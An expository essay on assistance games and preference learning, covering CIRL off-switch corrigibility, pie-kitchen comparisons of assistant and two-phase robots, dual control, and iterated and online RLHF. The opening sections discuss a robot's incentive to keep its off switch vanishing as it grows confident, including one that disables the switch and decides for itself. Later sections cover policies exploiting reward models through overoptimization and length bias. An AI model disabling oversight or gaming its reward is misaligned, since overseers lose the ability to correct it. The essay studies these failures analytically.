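An assistant's caution depends on its uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence comes in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's incentive to leave its off switch working falls to zero as its belief narrows. If its belief about U is normal with a mean of 4 and the person never errs, the incentive is 1.6 at a standard deviation of 8, 0.33 at 4, and 0.02 at 2. Critics object that this happens whether or not the belief is correct, so the robot may stop deferring just when it is most mistaken. *CIRL Corrigibility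 is Fragile* is one essay on the subject. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and corrigibility means that a system accepts correction.

Suppose the robot assumes that a person who wants her desk leaves it unused on half of all days, while a person who doesn't want it never uses it. Each unused day then doubles the odds that Alice doesn't want her desk. If those odds start at 7 to 3, they reach 28 to 3 after two unused days, a probability just above 0.9, and the robot throws the desk out without asking. But if Alice was on holiday, the unused days were not evidence about what she wants, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 0.7, where asking is worth 2 more than acting.

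Defenders can reply that a robot with a correct model ought to become less cautious as it learns. Suppose asking Alice a question carries a penalty of 1, and throwing out a desk she wants carries a penalty of 10. Once the robot is 95% sure she doesn't want the desk, asking avoids an average penalty of only 0.5, so it would waste her time. The robot also stays cautious for longer when a mistake would be worse. If p is the probability that she doesn't want the desk and C is the penalty for wrongly throwing it out, the robot should ask as long as (1 − p) × C is more than 1. It stops asking at p = 0.9 when C is 10, but keeps asking until p = 0.999 when C is 1,000, as it might be for a desk full of family papers.

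This helps if the model is roughly right, but it gives little protection against the holiday, because nine unused days are enough to push the robot's belief past 0.999.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer, but that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian belief. The loss from extra uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that their model is limited because the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of evidence. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

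Extra uncertainty can't help if the true reward is missing from the set the robot considers. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that takes orders from a person but may disobey when it expects to do better. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, it keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. He identified limiting the robot's impact and letting people keep revising its incentives as theoretical solutions.

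Risk-averse planning over a learned belief can also fail, because the robot samples reward functions from that belief. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to Alice wanting the desk and samples 50 reward functions, there is a 61 percent chance that she wants the desk in none of them. The planner then assigns no risk to throwing the desk out.

Attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward don't weaken in this way, because the designer sets the size of the penalty and the list of other goals in advance. But the penalty also doesn't weaken when the robot learns something true. Once Alice says she doesn't want the desk, an assistant that trusts her answer throws it out, while a robot with a large enough fixed penalty still leaves it in the room. Krakovna and colleagues limit this problem by choosing the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task, so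 the designer has to check beforehand that this is possible.

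## When learning the reward first costs nothing

In the pie example, the assistant earned 9 and the best two-phase robot earned 5. A designer choosing between them needs to know whether the assistant can ever earn less, and in which kitchens the two earn the same. A short proof answers the first question, under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### Ranking three robots

Suppose a third robot already knows which filling Alice wants. It makes the crust while she is out, adds the right filling without asking, and earns 10. No robot that has to learn her preference can do better on average.

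To prove this in general, let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward if the robot follows policy π and the person's true reward parameter is θ. The policy may use everything the robot has seen so far. The three robots earn:

- θ known: Σ_θ P(θ) × max_π V(π, θ)
- assistance: max_π Σ_θ P(θ) × V(π, θ)
- two-phase: the same as assistance, but with π limited to a smaller set, Π₂

Π₂ contains the policies that a two-phase robot can carry out. Under these policies, the robot does no work before the switching time and uses no new evidence about θ after it.

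Take the assistant's best policy and call it π*. For every θ, the robot that knows θ can do at least as well as π*, because it could always follow π* and ignore what it knows. Averaging over θ preserves this, so knowing θ is worth at least as much as optimal assistance. The assistant, in turn, could follow any policy in Π₂, and the best choice from a larger set is never worse than the best choice from a smaller one. So

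value with θ known ≥ value of optimal assistance ≥ value of the best two-phase policy

For the pie, this is 10 ≥ 9 ≥ 5. The gap of 1 comes from the burden on Alice of being asked, and the gap of 4 comes from the two-phase robot serving dinner late. The two designs tie exactly when at least one of the assistant's best policies is in Π₂.

### What the ranking assumes

A fair comparison gives both robots the same clock and the same penalties. Suppose Alice filled in a questionnaire the evening before and the comparison ignored her effort. A two-phase robot that had read it would earn 10 and beat the assistant's 9, but only because it had evidence the assistant lacked. Comparisons that leave out the time and effort of the learning phase favor two-phase learning in this way.

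Both robots also need the same correct model of the person. Suppose Alice is at home when the robot starts, then goes out and comes back with a bag of fruit. Both robots believe that she always buys the fruit she wants in her pie, but in fact she buys whatever is cheapest. The assistant skips the question to avoid the penalty of 1 for asking, makes the crust and waits for the fruit. It expects to earn 10 but earns 3.3. The two-phase robot has the same false belief, but it must learn what she wants before it starts cooking. Waiting to see the fruit would delay the crust, so it asks her at the start and earns 9. With a correct model, the assistant would also have asked, and both would have earned 9.

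The assistant also has to find its best policy. The formula takes a maximum over all policies, which a real planner can often only approximate, and an assistant with an approximate policy may not beat a two-phase robot that solves its simpler problem exactly.

The ranking is based on averages over the prior. On one evening in three, a robot that fills the pie with apple at once happens to be right and earns 10, more than the assistant earns that evening. The ranking also covers a single episode, whereas Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add up the shortfall over many rounds and let the person's preference change between rounds.

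Finally, Alice has to behave the same way toward both robots. If she explained herself more carefully to the two-phase robot because she knew it would soon stop learning from her, it would have better evidence than the assistant and could get more reward.

### Four changes to the kitchen

The payoffs are the same as before, with 10 for the right pie, a loss of 4 if the robot starts only after Alice returns, and a loss of 1 for asking a question.

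| Kitchen | Filling known | Assistance | Two-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Alice is home from the start | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Nobody can reach Alice all evening | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Each filling needs its own crust | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Own crusts, dough for two pies | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |

If Alice is home from the start, the two-phase robot can ask which filling she wants, then make the crust and fill it on time. The assistant can't do better, because once Alice answers, nothing else it could learn would affect the pie. The two robots tie only if she answers without delay. Suppose she is on a phone call, and waiting for her to finish delays dinner, which reduces the reward by d. The assistant makes the crust during the call and still earns 9, while the two-phase robot earns 9 − d. The gap grows with d until it reaches 5.7, and beyond that the two-phase robot does better by guessing,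 so the gap stops growing.

If nobody can reach Alice, neither robot can learn anything, so both make the crust early and guess, averaging 3.3. Being able to revise its plan doesn't help the assistant here, and planning on the average reward is optimal. The robots also tie if Alice calls after the pie has gone into the oven, because the evidence comes too late to use.

In the kitchen where each filling needs its own crust, the evidence arrives in time, but the assistant can do nothing useful before then. Starting early means choosing a filling before asking Alice, which earns 3.3. Waiting to ask her earns 5, so the assistant waits, as the two-phase robot does. If the fillings shared even one step, the assistant would earn more than the two-phase robot. For example, if all three pies needed a hot oven, and preheating it while Alice was out saved 1 of the 4 lost by a late start, the assistant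 would earn 6.

Early work can also be useful when each pie needs its own crust, if the robot has dough for a second pie. The assistant makes an apple crust while Alice is out, and when she gets home it asks which pie she wants. One time in three she wants apple, and the robot earns 10 − 1 = 9. Otherwise it starts again with the right crust and earns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so the average is about 6.3. The two-phase robot still earns 5, because it can't ask which pie Alice wants after it starts making one.

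The spare dough lets the assistant recover from a wrong guess, but a crust is wasted. This happens two times in three, so if a wasted crust reduces the reward by w, the assistant earns 6.3 − 0.67w on average. This is more than 5 only if w is below 2. Otherwise, the assistant goes back to waiting and the two designs tie again.

### Translating one problem into the other

The table gives examples of an equivalence that Shah and his co-authors proved in general. We can turn any active reward learning problem into a two-phase communicative assistance problem, or the reverse, and an optimal solution to one gives an optimal solution to the other. "Communicative" means that the person affects events only by sending information. Shah said on TalkRL that "two-phase" and "communicative" have technical definitions but mean roughly what one would expect.

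The result holds because each problem can be built from the other. In an active reward learning problem, the robot asks k questions from a set Q, and the rule f turns the answers into a policy. Adding k steps before the work begins makes this an assistance problem. During these steps, the robot can only ask questions from Q, the person answers according to π_H(c | q, θ), the kitchen does not change, and every action has reward 0. The kitchen's starting state is drawn at random after the questions end, because a reward learner chooses its questions without seeing that state. From then on, the robot works and the person does nothing. The extra steps multiply all later rewards by γ^k, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

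The opposite direction starts with an assistance problem that is communicative and two-phase. The robot's actions before the switching time become the questions, and the person's replies become the answers. After the switch, the robot faces a decision problem with an uncertain reward that no later evidence can clarify. The assistant's policy before the switch is a rule for choosing questions, and its policy after the switch, which depends on the replies, is the rule f.

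Questions in active reward learning don't reduce the reward, so Alice's penalty of 1 per question needs an adjustment. If we apply the same penalty in both problems, the translation still works, because the two robots ask the same questions and lose the same amount of reward.

Assistance is therefore more general. A designer can express every active reward learning problem as an assistance problem, but the original pie problem has no exact counterpart in reward learning. The closest reward learning problem leaves out the early crust and is worth 5.

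The designs can also tie on a problem that isn't two-phase. The kitchen with separate crusts isn't two-phase, because the robot could start on a crust before asking, but it has no reason to. If a problem meets the two conditions, finishing the learning first loses nothing; otherwise, a designer still has to compare the designs' values.

The translation keeps the person's answers fixed, which matters even if the two phases stay separate. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the robot first learns and then acts alone. They proved that demonstrating the task as an expert would isn't always the best way to teach it. In the office-supply game, a person who slightly prefers staples does better by making one paperclip and one staple, although the robot acts on its average estimate of θ either way. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell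 reports that solutions with such teaching can be substantially more efficient than methods like imitation learning, which copies what a person does. He also studied a robot helping someone who doesn't yet know which of several options is best. That person can use her actions purely as a code, which can make learning as fast as possible, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her actions differently from how she encoded them.

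### Caution and probing

Control engineers faced a similar choice decades earlier, when they had to steer machines whose properties they didn't fully know. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an input to such a machine moves it and may also reveal how it works. He called this *dual control*.

*Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) compares two kinds of policy for such problems. A *feedback* policy uses every measurement made so far, but it can adapt only passively, by learning from whatever happens. A *closed-loop* policy also plans for the measurements still to come, so it can also adapt actively, by choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. Alternating reward learning is a feedback policy, and assistance is a closed-loop one.

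Two years later, *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if everything goes as predicted. The *caution* part covers uncertainty that the controller can't reduce but can make more or less harmful, for example by pushing hard on a control whose effect is very uncertain. The *probing* part covers uncertainty that will remain at later decisions, which the controller can reduce by experimenting now.

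Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this on a small example. A controller has two moves to keep a drifting quantity near zero, without knowing how strongly, or even in which direction, its control acts. The controller is like a robot trying to cool a hot kitchen with an unlabeled dial that might heat the room or cool it. Large turns of the dial and bad temperatures both add to the cost. Bar-Shalom and Tse varied the example's settings to make seven cases and simulated each case 10,000 times to estimate each method's average cost.

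In one case, the dial was equally likely to heat or cool the room. A controller that treated its best estimate as the truth left the dial alone, because it estimated that the dial had no effect. It therefore learned nothing about the dial, and its average cost was 24.10. The best first move was to turn the dial by 1.67, which lowered the average cost by about 27 percent, to 17.60. Turning the dial could make the room hotter at first, but it showed which way to turn it next.

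In another case, the controller had a rough estimate of what the dial did. If it treated that estimate as exact, it turned the dial by 5.30, at a cost of 17.18. The best turn was 2.46, at a cost of 12.50. The smaller turn was better because a large turn of a poorly understood dial can go badly wrong. The kitchen robot that received only the most likely reward function made the same kind of mistake when it brewed coffee instead of hot chocolate.

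One method in the test, open-loop optimal feedback, is close to alternating reward learning. At each step, it plans with its full current uncertainty as though no more evidence would come, then plans again after the next measurement. This makes it cautious, but it never probes to learn more. Its cost was within half a percent of the best possible in five of the seven cases, about 5 percent above it in a sixth, and 37 percent above it in the case where the dial was equally likely to heat or cool.

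These numbers suggest that a robot can often replan on its current belief and lose very little. But the example favored this method, as Bar-Shalom and Tse acknowledged. With only two moves, better information had little time to help, and in most cases the controller learned about the dial by accident while using it for its main job.

Their own closed-loop method, which estimated the value of future measurements approximately, did better than open-loop optimal feedback with the ambiguous dial and worse in the other six cases. In one of those six, it also did worse than the method that treated its best estimate as correct. These results don't contradict the ranking, which compares the best policies of each kind, but they show that an approximation can easily cancel the advantage of planning for future measurements.

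### When estimating and acting can be separate

For some problems, control engineers have proved that separating estimation from control does not reduce performance. Under the *separation principle*, the controller can summarize its evidence in one estimate of the hidden state and choose its action from that estimate. *Certainty equivalence* is a stronger property, under which the controller can find the formula for the best action when the state is known and then apply it to the estimate.

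Suppose the robot sets the heating in Alice's study each day. The temperature she likes, θ, is uncertain, with a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4, and her discomfort is the square of the difference between θ and the setting a. Her expected discomfort is

E[(a − θ)²] = (a − 20)² + 4

The 4 doesn't depend on a, so the best setting for one day is 20, just as it would be if the robot knew she liked 20. If there is a second day, and Alice tells the robot each evening roughly what temperature she would have liked, the robot's remaining variance on the second day is the same whatever it did on the first, so it should still choose 20. One module can therefore estimate θ while another sets the dial, and the robot does no worse by planning without regard to what it will learn.

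The 1974 theorem covers a wider class of such problems. The cost must be quadratic, and the state must change linearly with the control, apart from random disturbances that average zero and are independent of one another and of the measurement errors. The measurements can be of any kind. For these problems, Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of the cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect, meaning that the spread of the controller's belief after each measurement doesn't depend on its past actions.

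Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one direction of this theorem. Certainty equivalence does follow if the control has no dual effect, but it can also hold when the control has one. In their counterexample, the only useful measurement is whether the state is above or below zero.

The study heating can be changed to work in much the same way. Suppose Alice says only "too warm" or "too cold", and the robot's belief about θ is a normal distribution. How much the robot learns now depends on the temperature it sets. At 20 degrees, the two replies are equally likely, and hearing one removes about 64 percent of the variance on average. At 22 degrees, "too warm" is much more likely, and the reply removes only about 44 percent on average. The most informative setting, 20 degrees, is also the most comfortable for the day itself,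 with an expected discomfort of 4 instead of 8 at 22 degrees. A robot that ignores the value of information therefore still makes the right choice. Derpich and Yüksel later gave a weaker version of "no dual effect" that still guarantees certainty equivalence.

### Evidence that comes anyway

The absence of a dual effect is enough only because the theorem also assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In a kitchen with pies, a robot can do much worse by ignoring future evidence, even if its actions don't affect that evidence.

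Suppose Alice always sends a message at six o'clock naming her filling, without being asked, so the robot's actions don't affect what it learns. The assistant makes the crust, waits for the message and earns 10. An alternating robot with even a slight reason to finish early puts in a filling before six and earns 3.3. The best two-phase robot does nothing until the message comes, so it starts late and earns 6. The assistant does better only because it plans around evidence that will arrive anyway.

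Now suppose Alice will name her filling only if the robot asks. A robot that delays adding the filling in case she sends a message, but never considers asking her, gets no message and has to guess. It earns 3.3, while the assistant earns 9. To close this gap, the robot has to account for how its own actions affect what it learns.

These two failures need different fixes. An alternating robot with a good method of choosing questions may still put in the filling before Alice comes home to answer one. An alternating robot told only to postpone every irreversible step until six o'clock does as well as the assistant when the message comes unasked, but it has no reason to send a question. The original pie example needs both fixes, because Alice isn't home when the work starts and doesn't volunteer the answer.

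The robot can change the heating in the study every day, so a poor choice today doesn't limit tomorrow's choice. What Alice will say later doesn't affect which setting is best now.

### A bound for a robot that doesn't plan for learning

In some problems, a robot that ignores what it will learn later still has a performance guarantee. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proves one for the helper action MDP, a restricted version of the hidden-goal model of assistance.

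In this version, every action the person can take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to walk through. The assistant offers one helper action at each step. If it suits her goal, she accepts it and the assistant gets a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores it and carries on as she would have done, and the assistant gets 0. The setup therefore assumes that the person is competent without help and recognizes good help, and that wrong help is harmless.

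Fern and Tadepalli's myopic assistant keeps a list of the goals still consistent with the person's actions. At each step, it offers the action that suits the largest share of these goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. It doesn't consider what it will learn from the person's response. Its *regret* is the extra reward an assistant that knew the goal would have earned, which here is the number of offers the person rejects. They proved that its expected regret is at most H(P), the entropy of the prior over goals.

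The proof relies on each rejected offer eliminating at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant offers flour and Alice takes a saucepan instead. This rules out every goal that flour suits, because she would have accepted it. If those goals had at least half of the remaining probability, at most half is left. If they had less than half, so did the goals that the saucepan suits, because the assistant offered the action that suited the largest share of the probability. Only goals that the saucepan suits remain possible, so less than half is left.

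After n rejections, the remaining goals therefore have a total prior probability of at most 2^(−n). The true goal is always among them, so its prior probability P(g) is also at most 2^(−n), which means n is at most −log₂ P(g). Averaging this bound over the goals gives the entropy.

If Alice might be making any of eight equally likely dishes, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant makes at most three wrong offers however many steps the recipe has. Doubling the menu to sixteen dishes raises that limit by one. If the assistant's prior is wrong, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones. Fern and Tadepalli also built a problem in which every assistant has an expected regret of at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. With eight goals, that minimum is 1.5, so a better planner could at most halve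 the myopic bound of 3 on that problem.

Because the best assistant can't earn more than one that knows the goal, this result also limits what planning for evidence can add in such problems. The myopic assistant earns at most H(P) less than the optimal one. If the person has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal, the myopic assistant does as well as the optimal one. Her next action is then the same whatever the assistant offers, so the offer affects neither what the assistant learns nor what happens next, and the best offer for the current step is also the best overall.

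Fern and Tadepalli point out that many everyday assistants roughly fit these conditions. Their examples include auto-complete and a program that suggests folders for saving a file. A good folder suggestion saves a few clicks, and the user can ignore a bad one.

The bound doesn't cover hidden-goal problems in general. It doesn't cover the pie, for example, because Alice can't ignore cherries the robot has already put into her only crust. If that mistake spoiled the rest of a forty-step evening, a single wrong guess could lose nearly forty steps of reward, even though the entropy of three equally likely fillings is only 1.6 bits.

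## Online and iterated preference learning

The robots discussed so far either finished learning before they started work or kept learning throughout the job. Most AI systems that learn from human preferences today fall in between. They are typically language models, which write responses to a user's request (the *prompt*). People compare the responses, and developers use the comparisons to change the model. How much this helps depends on when developers receive the comparisons and what the comparisons can still change.

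### Three times for feedback to return

Suppose Alice and thousands of other people use a cooking program that runs on a language model. Each conversation is one episode. Alice asks for a pie recipe and gets one for apple pie, but she wanted cherry.

The user's feedback may reach the program within the episode, if she writes "cherry, please" and the program corrects the recipe, or if it asks her about the filling before writing. It may reach the program between episodes, if the developers update it every night so that her reaction affects what it writes the next day. Or it may reach the program between training rounds, if they collect reactions for months and then train a new version on all of them.

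| Method | When new human feedback arrives | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline preference learning | Once, before optimization | Nothing after that |
| Iterated preference learning | Between training rounds | The next version of the policy |
| Online preference learning | Between episodes, usually in small batches | The next batch of responses |
| Assistance | Within an episode | The rest of the same episode |

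Assistance describes what a system does, while the other rows describe how developers train one. A program trained offline may therefore still ask Alice about the filling.

Iterated and online preference learning are the same loop with rounds of different lengths. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested several schedules with up to 200,000 comparisons. Their offline method collected all the comparisons before training the policy, their periodic method trained a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and their online method adjusted its policy after every 64.

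Researchers also use "online" for any method in which the model keeps writing new responses during training. Many of these methods score the responses with a fixed reward model and collect no new human feedback, so they are offline on the scale above. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most existing systems of this kind collect their preference data once, from policies that don't change. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a category for active learning, in which the model chooses what to ask the people who compare its responses.

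### One round of iterated training

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons during training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first use of repeated rounds for language models. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring responses, and blamed a shortage of such responses in its training data.

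Each round begins with a policy. In the first round, this is the *reference model*, π_ref, which has usually been trained on responses that people wrote. The policy generates two responses, y_0 and y_1, to each prompt x, and a person chooses the better one.

The developers then fit a reward model R(x, y), a neural network that gives each response a score. They need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

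P(y_0 preferred to y_1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_0)))

If two responses have equal scores, the person chooses each with probability 0.5. If one is a point ahead, she chooses it with probability 0.73, and if it is two points ahead, 0.88. This is the noisily rational model again, with two options. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score for the same prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

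Next, the developers optimize the policy. They look for the π that maximizes the average, over its own responses, of

R(x, y) − λ log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The subtracted term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the new policy produces some response eight times as often as the reference model did, that response loses about 2.1λ points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

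This optimization has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/λ)

Suppose the reference model writes two recipes equally often and one scores a point higher. The new policy writes the higher-scoring recipe 73 percent of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99.99 percent of the time with λ = 0.1. In practice, reinforcement learning only approximates these probabilities.

The new policy then writes the pairs for the next round, people compare them, and the developers refit the reward model and optimize again.

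### What a new round repairs

Suppose people like recipes of about 300 words best, and the reference model writes recipes of 100 to 300 words. People will usually prefer the longer of two recipes, so the reward model may learn that every extra word raises the score. Optimization then pushes the policy toward 900-word recipes, which get the highest scores even though nobody has compared recipes of that length.

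The reward model learned from the reference model's responses, and optimization moves the policy away from them. Researchers call the resulting failure *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. In a second round, people would compare 900-word recipes with 700-word ones and choose the shorter, and the refitted model's scores would no longer rise in a straight line with length.

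Wolf and colleagues measured this in simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the person, so they could check at any time how it scored the policy's responses. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models it optimized had 70 million. They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They set λ to 0.0001, so even a KL of 200 penalized the policy by only 0.02 points, a difference that would shift the probability of choosing a response from 50 to 50.5 percent.

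After one round, the simulated person's score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the reference model each round still had a positive score beyond that point. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Later rounds have both more data and newer data, and either could explain the improvement. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which by the fourth round is four times as many as in a single round. But training the reward model on only the newest comparisons also gave much better results than a single round, without using more data. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

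Better feedback did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting loses the earlier optimization but also removes the bad behavior the policy had learned. The experiments used small models and simulated preferences, and the gap between continuing and restarting narrowed for some methods when the reward model was larger.

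### What each round still ignores

Each optimization of the policy π uses only the current reward model R, as if R were final, although the developers intend to replace it. The loop is therefore a form of alternating reward learning spread over months.

This can keep the loop from collecting new comparisons where its reward model is wrong. Suppose the cooking program can write recipes in paragraphs or in numbered steps, and the reference model does each half the time. By chance, the first round's data put paragraphs 0.2 points ahead, which corresponds to people choosing them 55 percent of the time. If λ is 0.02, the new policy writes about 22,000 recipes in paragraphs for every one in steps. With 1,000 prompts and two recipes for each, there is only a 9 percent chance that the next round includes any recipe in steps. The first round's comparisons may still be in the data, but if people in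 fact prefer steps, the next round probably won't add any comparisons that correct the error.

Real training can narrow a model's output in a similar way. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice of the next word or part of a word in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Entropy fell substantially in training on math problems whenever the model learned from its own newly generated responses, and it fell less in training on ordinary user requests.

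A designer can widen the sampling or raise λ, but neither depends on which comparisons would most improve the reward model. A new round of preference learning also doesn't help the person who wanted cherry pie tonight, because her recipe was already wrong when the feedback reached the developers.

### Choosing comparisons for what they teach

Some methods take future learning into account. In their most elaborate method, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network produces its own version of the score, and all of them train on the same human choices. The scores tend to be similar on questions the choices have settled and to differ on the rest.

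For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The system asks about the pair on which the 100 variants disagree most, measured by the variance of their predicted choice probabilities. As in *Asking Easy Questions*, it isn't enough for the person's choice to be hard to predict. If every variant predicts 0.5, the variance is 0. If half predict 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16.

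In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

Other methods use *optimism*, which means valuing an uncertain option by how good it might be. Suppose the program estimates the value of writing paragraphs at 7, give or take 1, and of writing steps at 6, give or take 3. A policy that uses the averages writes paragraphs, while an optimistic policy compares the upper ends of the ranges, 8 and 9, and writes steps. If readers dislike the steps, their estimated value falls and the policy goes back to paragraphs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* credits such methods with important progress in learning from fewer comparisons.

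These methods are only a partial exception to the rule that each round treats its reward model as final. Asghari and colleagues choose among responses that the policy already writes, so if it has stopped writing recipes in steps, all 16 responses may be in paragraphs. Like the information rule for robots, their rule for choosing ignores how much an answer would improve later responses. They leave choosing the prompts and learning from multi-turn conversations to future work. The method gives the program no reason to ask Alice which filling she wants.

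### Online against offline training

Asghari and colleagues tested their four methods on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. A much larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated human raters. Each method's score was the average probability that this simulator would prefer the method's responses to the starting model's, on 1,000 prompts that no method had trained on.

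All the methods that collected new comparisons during training did much better than offline training. The one that also chose comparisons for how informative they would be needed fewer than 20,000 to match offline training with 200,000. The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency, is an extrapolation that compares a million comparisons for the online method with a billion for the offline one, 5,000 times as many as any offline run used. The same simulator supplied both the training choices and the final scores, so the experiment measures how quickly each method learns that simulator's preferences.

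Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. They used p − 1/2 as the training signal for a response, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one it is compared with. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal. Testing an online method without the constant could understate how well it can perform.

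Much of the other evidence concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

R(x, y) = λ log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when we put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, because the formula uses only differences between scores. So every policy implies a probability for each human choice, and DPO adjusts the policy until those probabilities fit the choices people made. This merges the reward model and the policy into one network, but it doesn't produce an assistant, because in offline DPO the learning still ends before the policy answers anyone.

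Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often DPO used fresh responses when training an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. In the offline condition, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the online condition, the current model wrote new ones at every training step. In the intermediate conditions, they updated the model that wrote the responses every 5, 10 or 100 steps. A program checked the answers to math problems, and a fixed reward model ranked the responses to ordinary user requests.

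| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Fresh responses every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here another language model, prefers a system's responses to those of a comparison system. Lanchantin and colleagues report a 56.6 percent relative increase in the AlpacaEval win rate from offline to online DPO, or about 26 points averaged over the two judges.

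Updating every 10 steps worked almost as well as updating at every step, and on math problems updating every 100 steps also worked about as well. Fresh responses therefore matter, but they can be somewhat out of date.

The experiment provides less evidence about fresh human feedback, because it collected none. The reward model stayed fixed, and online training used it to judge the current policy's responses. If the reward model approximates human judgment well, the result suggests what continued access to people would achieve, but more sampling can't correct the reward model's errors. The language model trained only on user requests fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent on Math500. Its responses also tended to grow longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias toward length.

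*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterative DPO consistently beat the offline version. Later training in that paper also uses a preference model fitted to the original offline data. The paper treats repeatedly writing and judging responses as a serious burden and proposes an offline method meant to keep the advantages of iteration. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also grants that online learning may often give better results but argues that offline methods still deserve study. The case for them is mostly practical, since a developer can reuse one dataset and doesn't need people available during training.

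### A recipe that never asks again

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng, et al., 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, is an example of strictly two-phase learning. It describes training a language model in eight stages, the last of which optimizes a learned reward. The researchers used a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, kept it fixed throughout, and collected no new human judgments. They took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset and ignored the human choices recorded there. The policy wrote new responses to the prompts, and the reward model scored them.

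Chang and colleagues knew that a policy can exploit a learned reward. They put this stage last, so that the policy would spend less time training on that reward, and reduced the scores of overlong responses. They also restricted the prompts, leaving out requests with complicated constraints because the reward model couldn't judge them reliably. Training on a more varied set of prompts raised the reward only slowly, while the model's scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

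With these limits, the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model compares responses, from 83.1 to 89.1 percent for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent for creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks that the researchers monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

Two-phase learning can evidently do well if the developer keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, but people had to find out where that was. Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts, saw how each affected the model and kept the one that worked. This is the kind of adjustment between runs that Hadfield-Menell described, and the reward model did not learn from it.

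### Learning for a preset time and then committing

There is also a theoretical argument against stopping at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the cooking program serves T readers, one after another, and answers each in either paragraphs or numbered steps. Each reader is either satisfied or not. One format satisfies more readers on average, by a margin Δ that the program doesn't know. The program's regret is how many more readers it would have satisfied by using the better format from the start.

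A learn-then-commit program tries each format n times and then uses whichever did better for everyone else. If Δ is large, it picks the right format but loses about n readers during the trial, ignoring constant factors. Chance can shift the difference between the two formats' averages by about 1/√n, so if Δ is about that size, the program may well commit to the worse format and lose about T/√n readers over the rest of its run.

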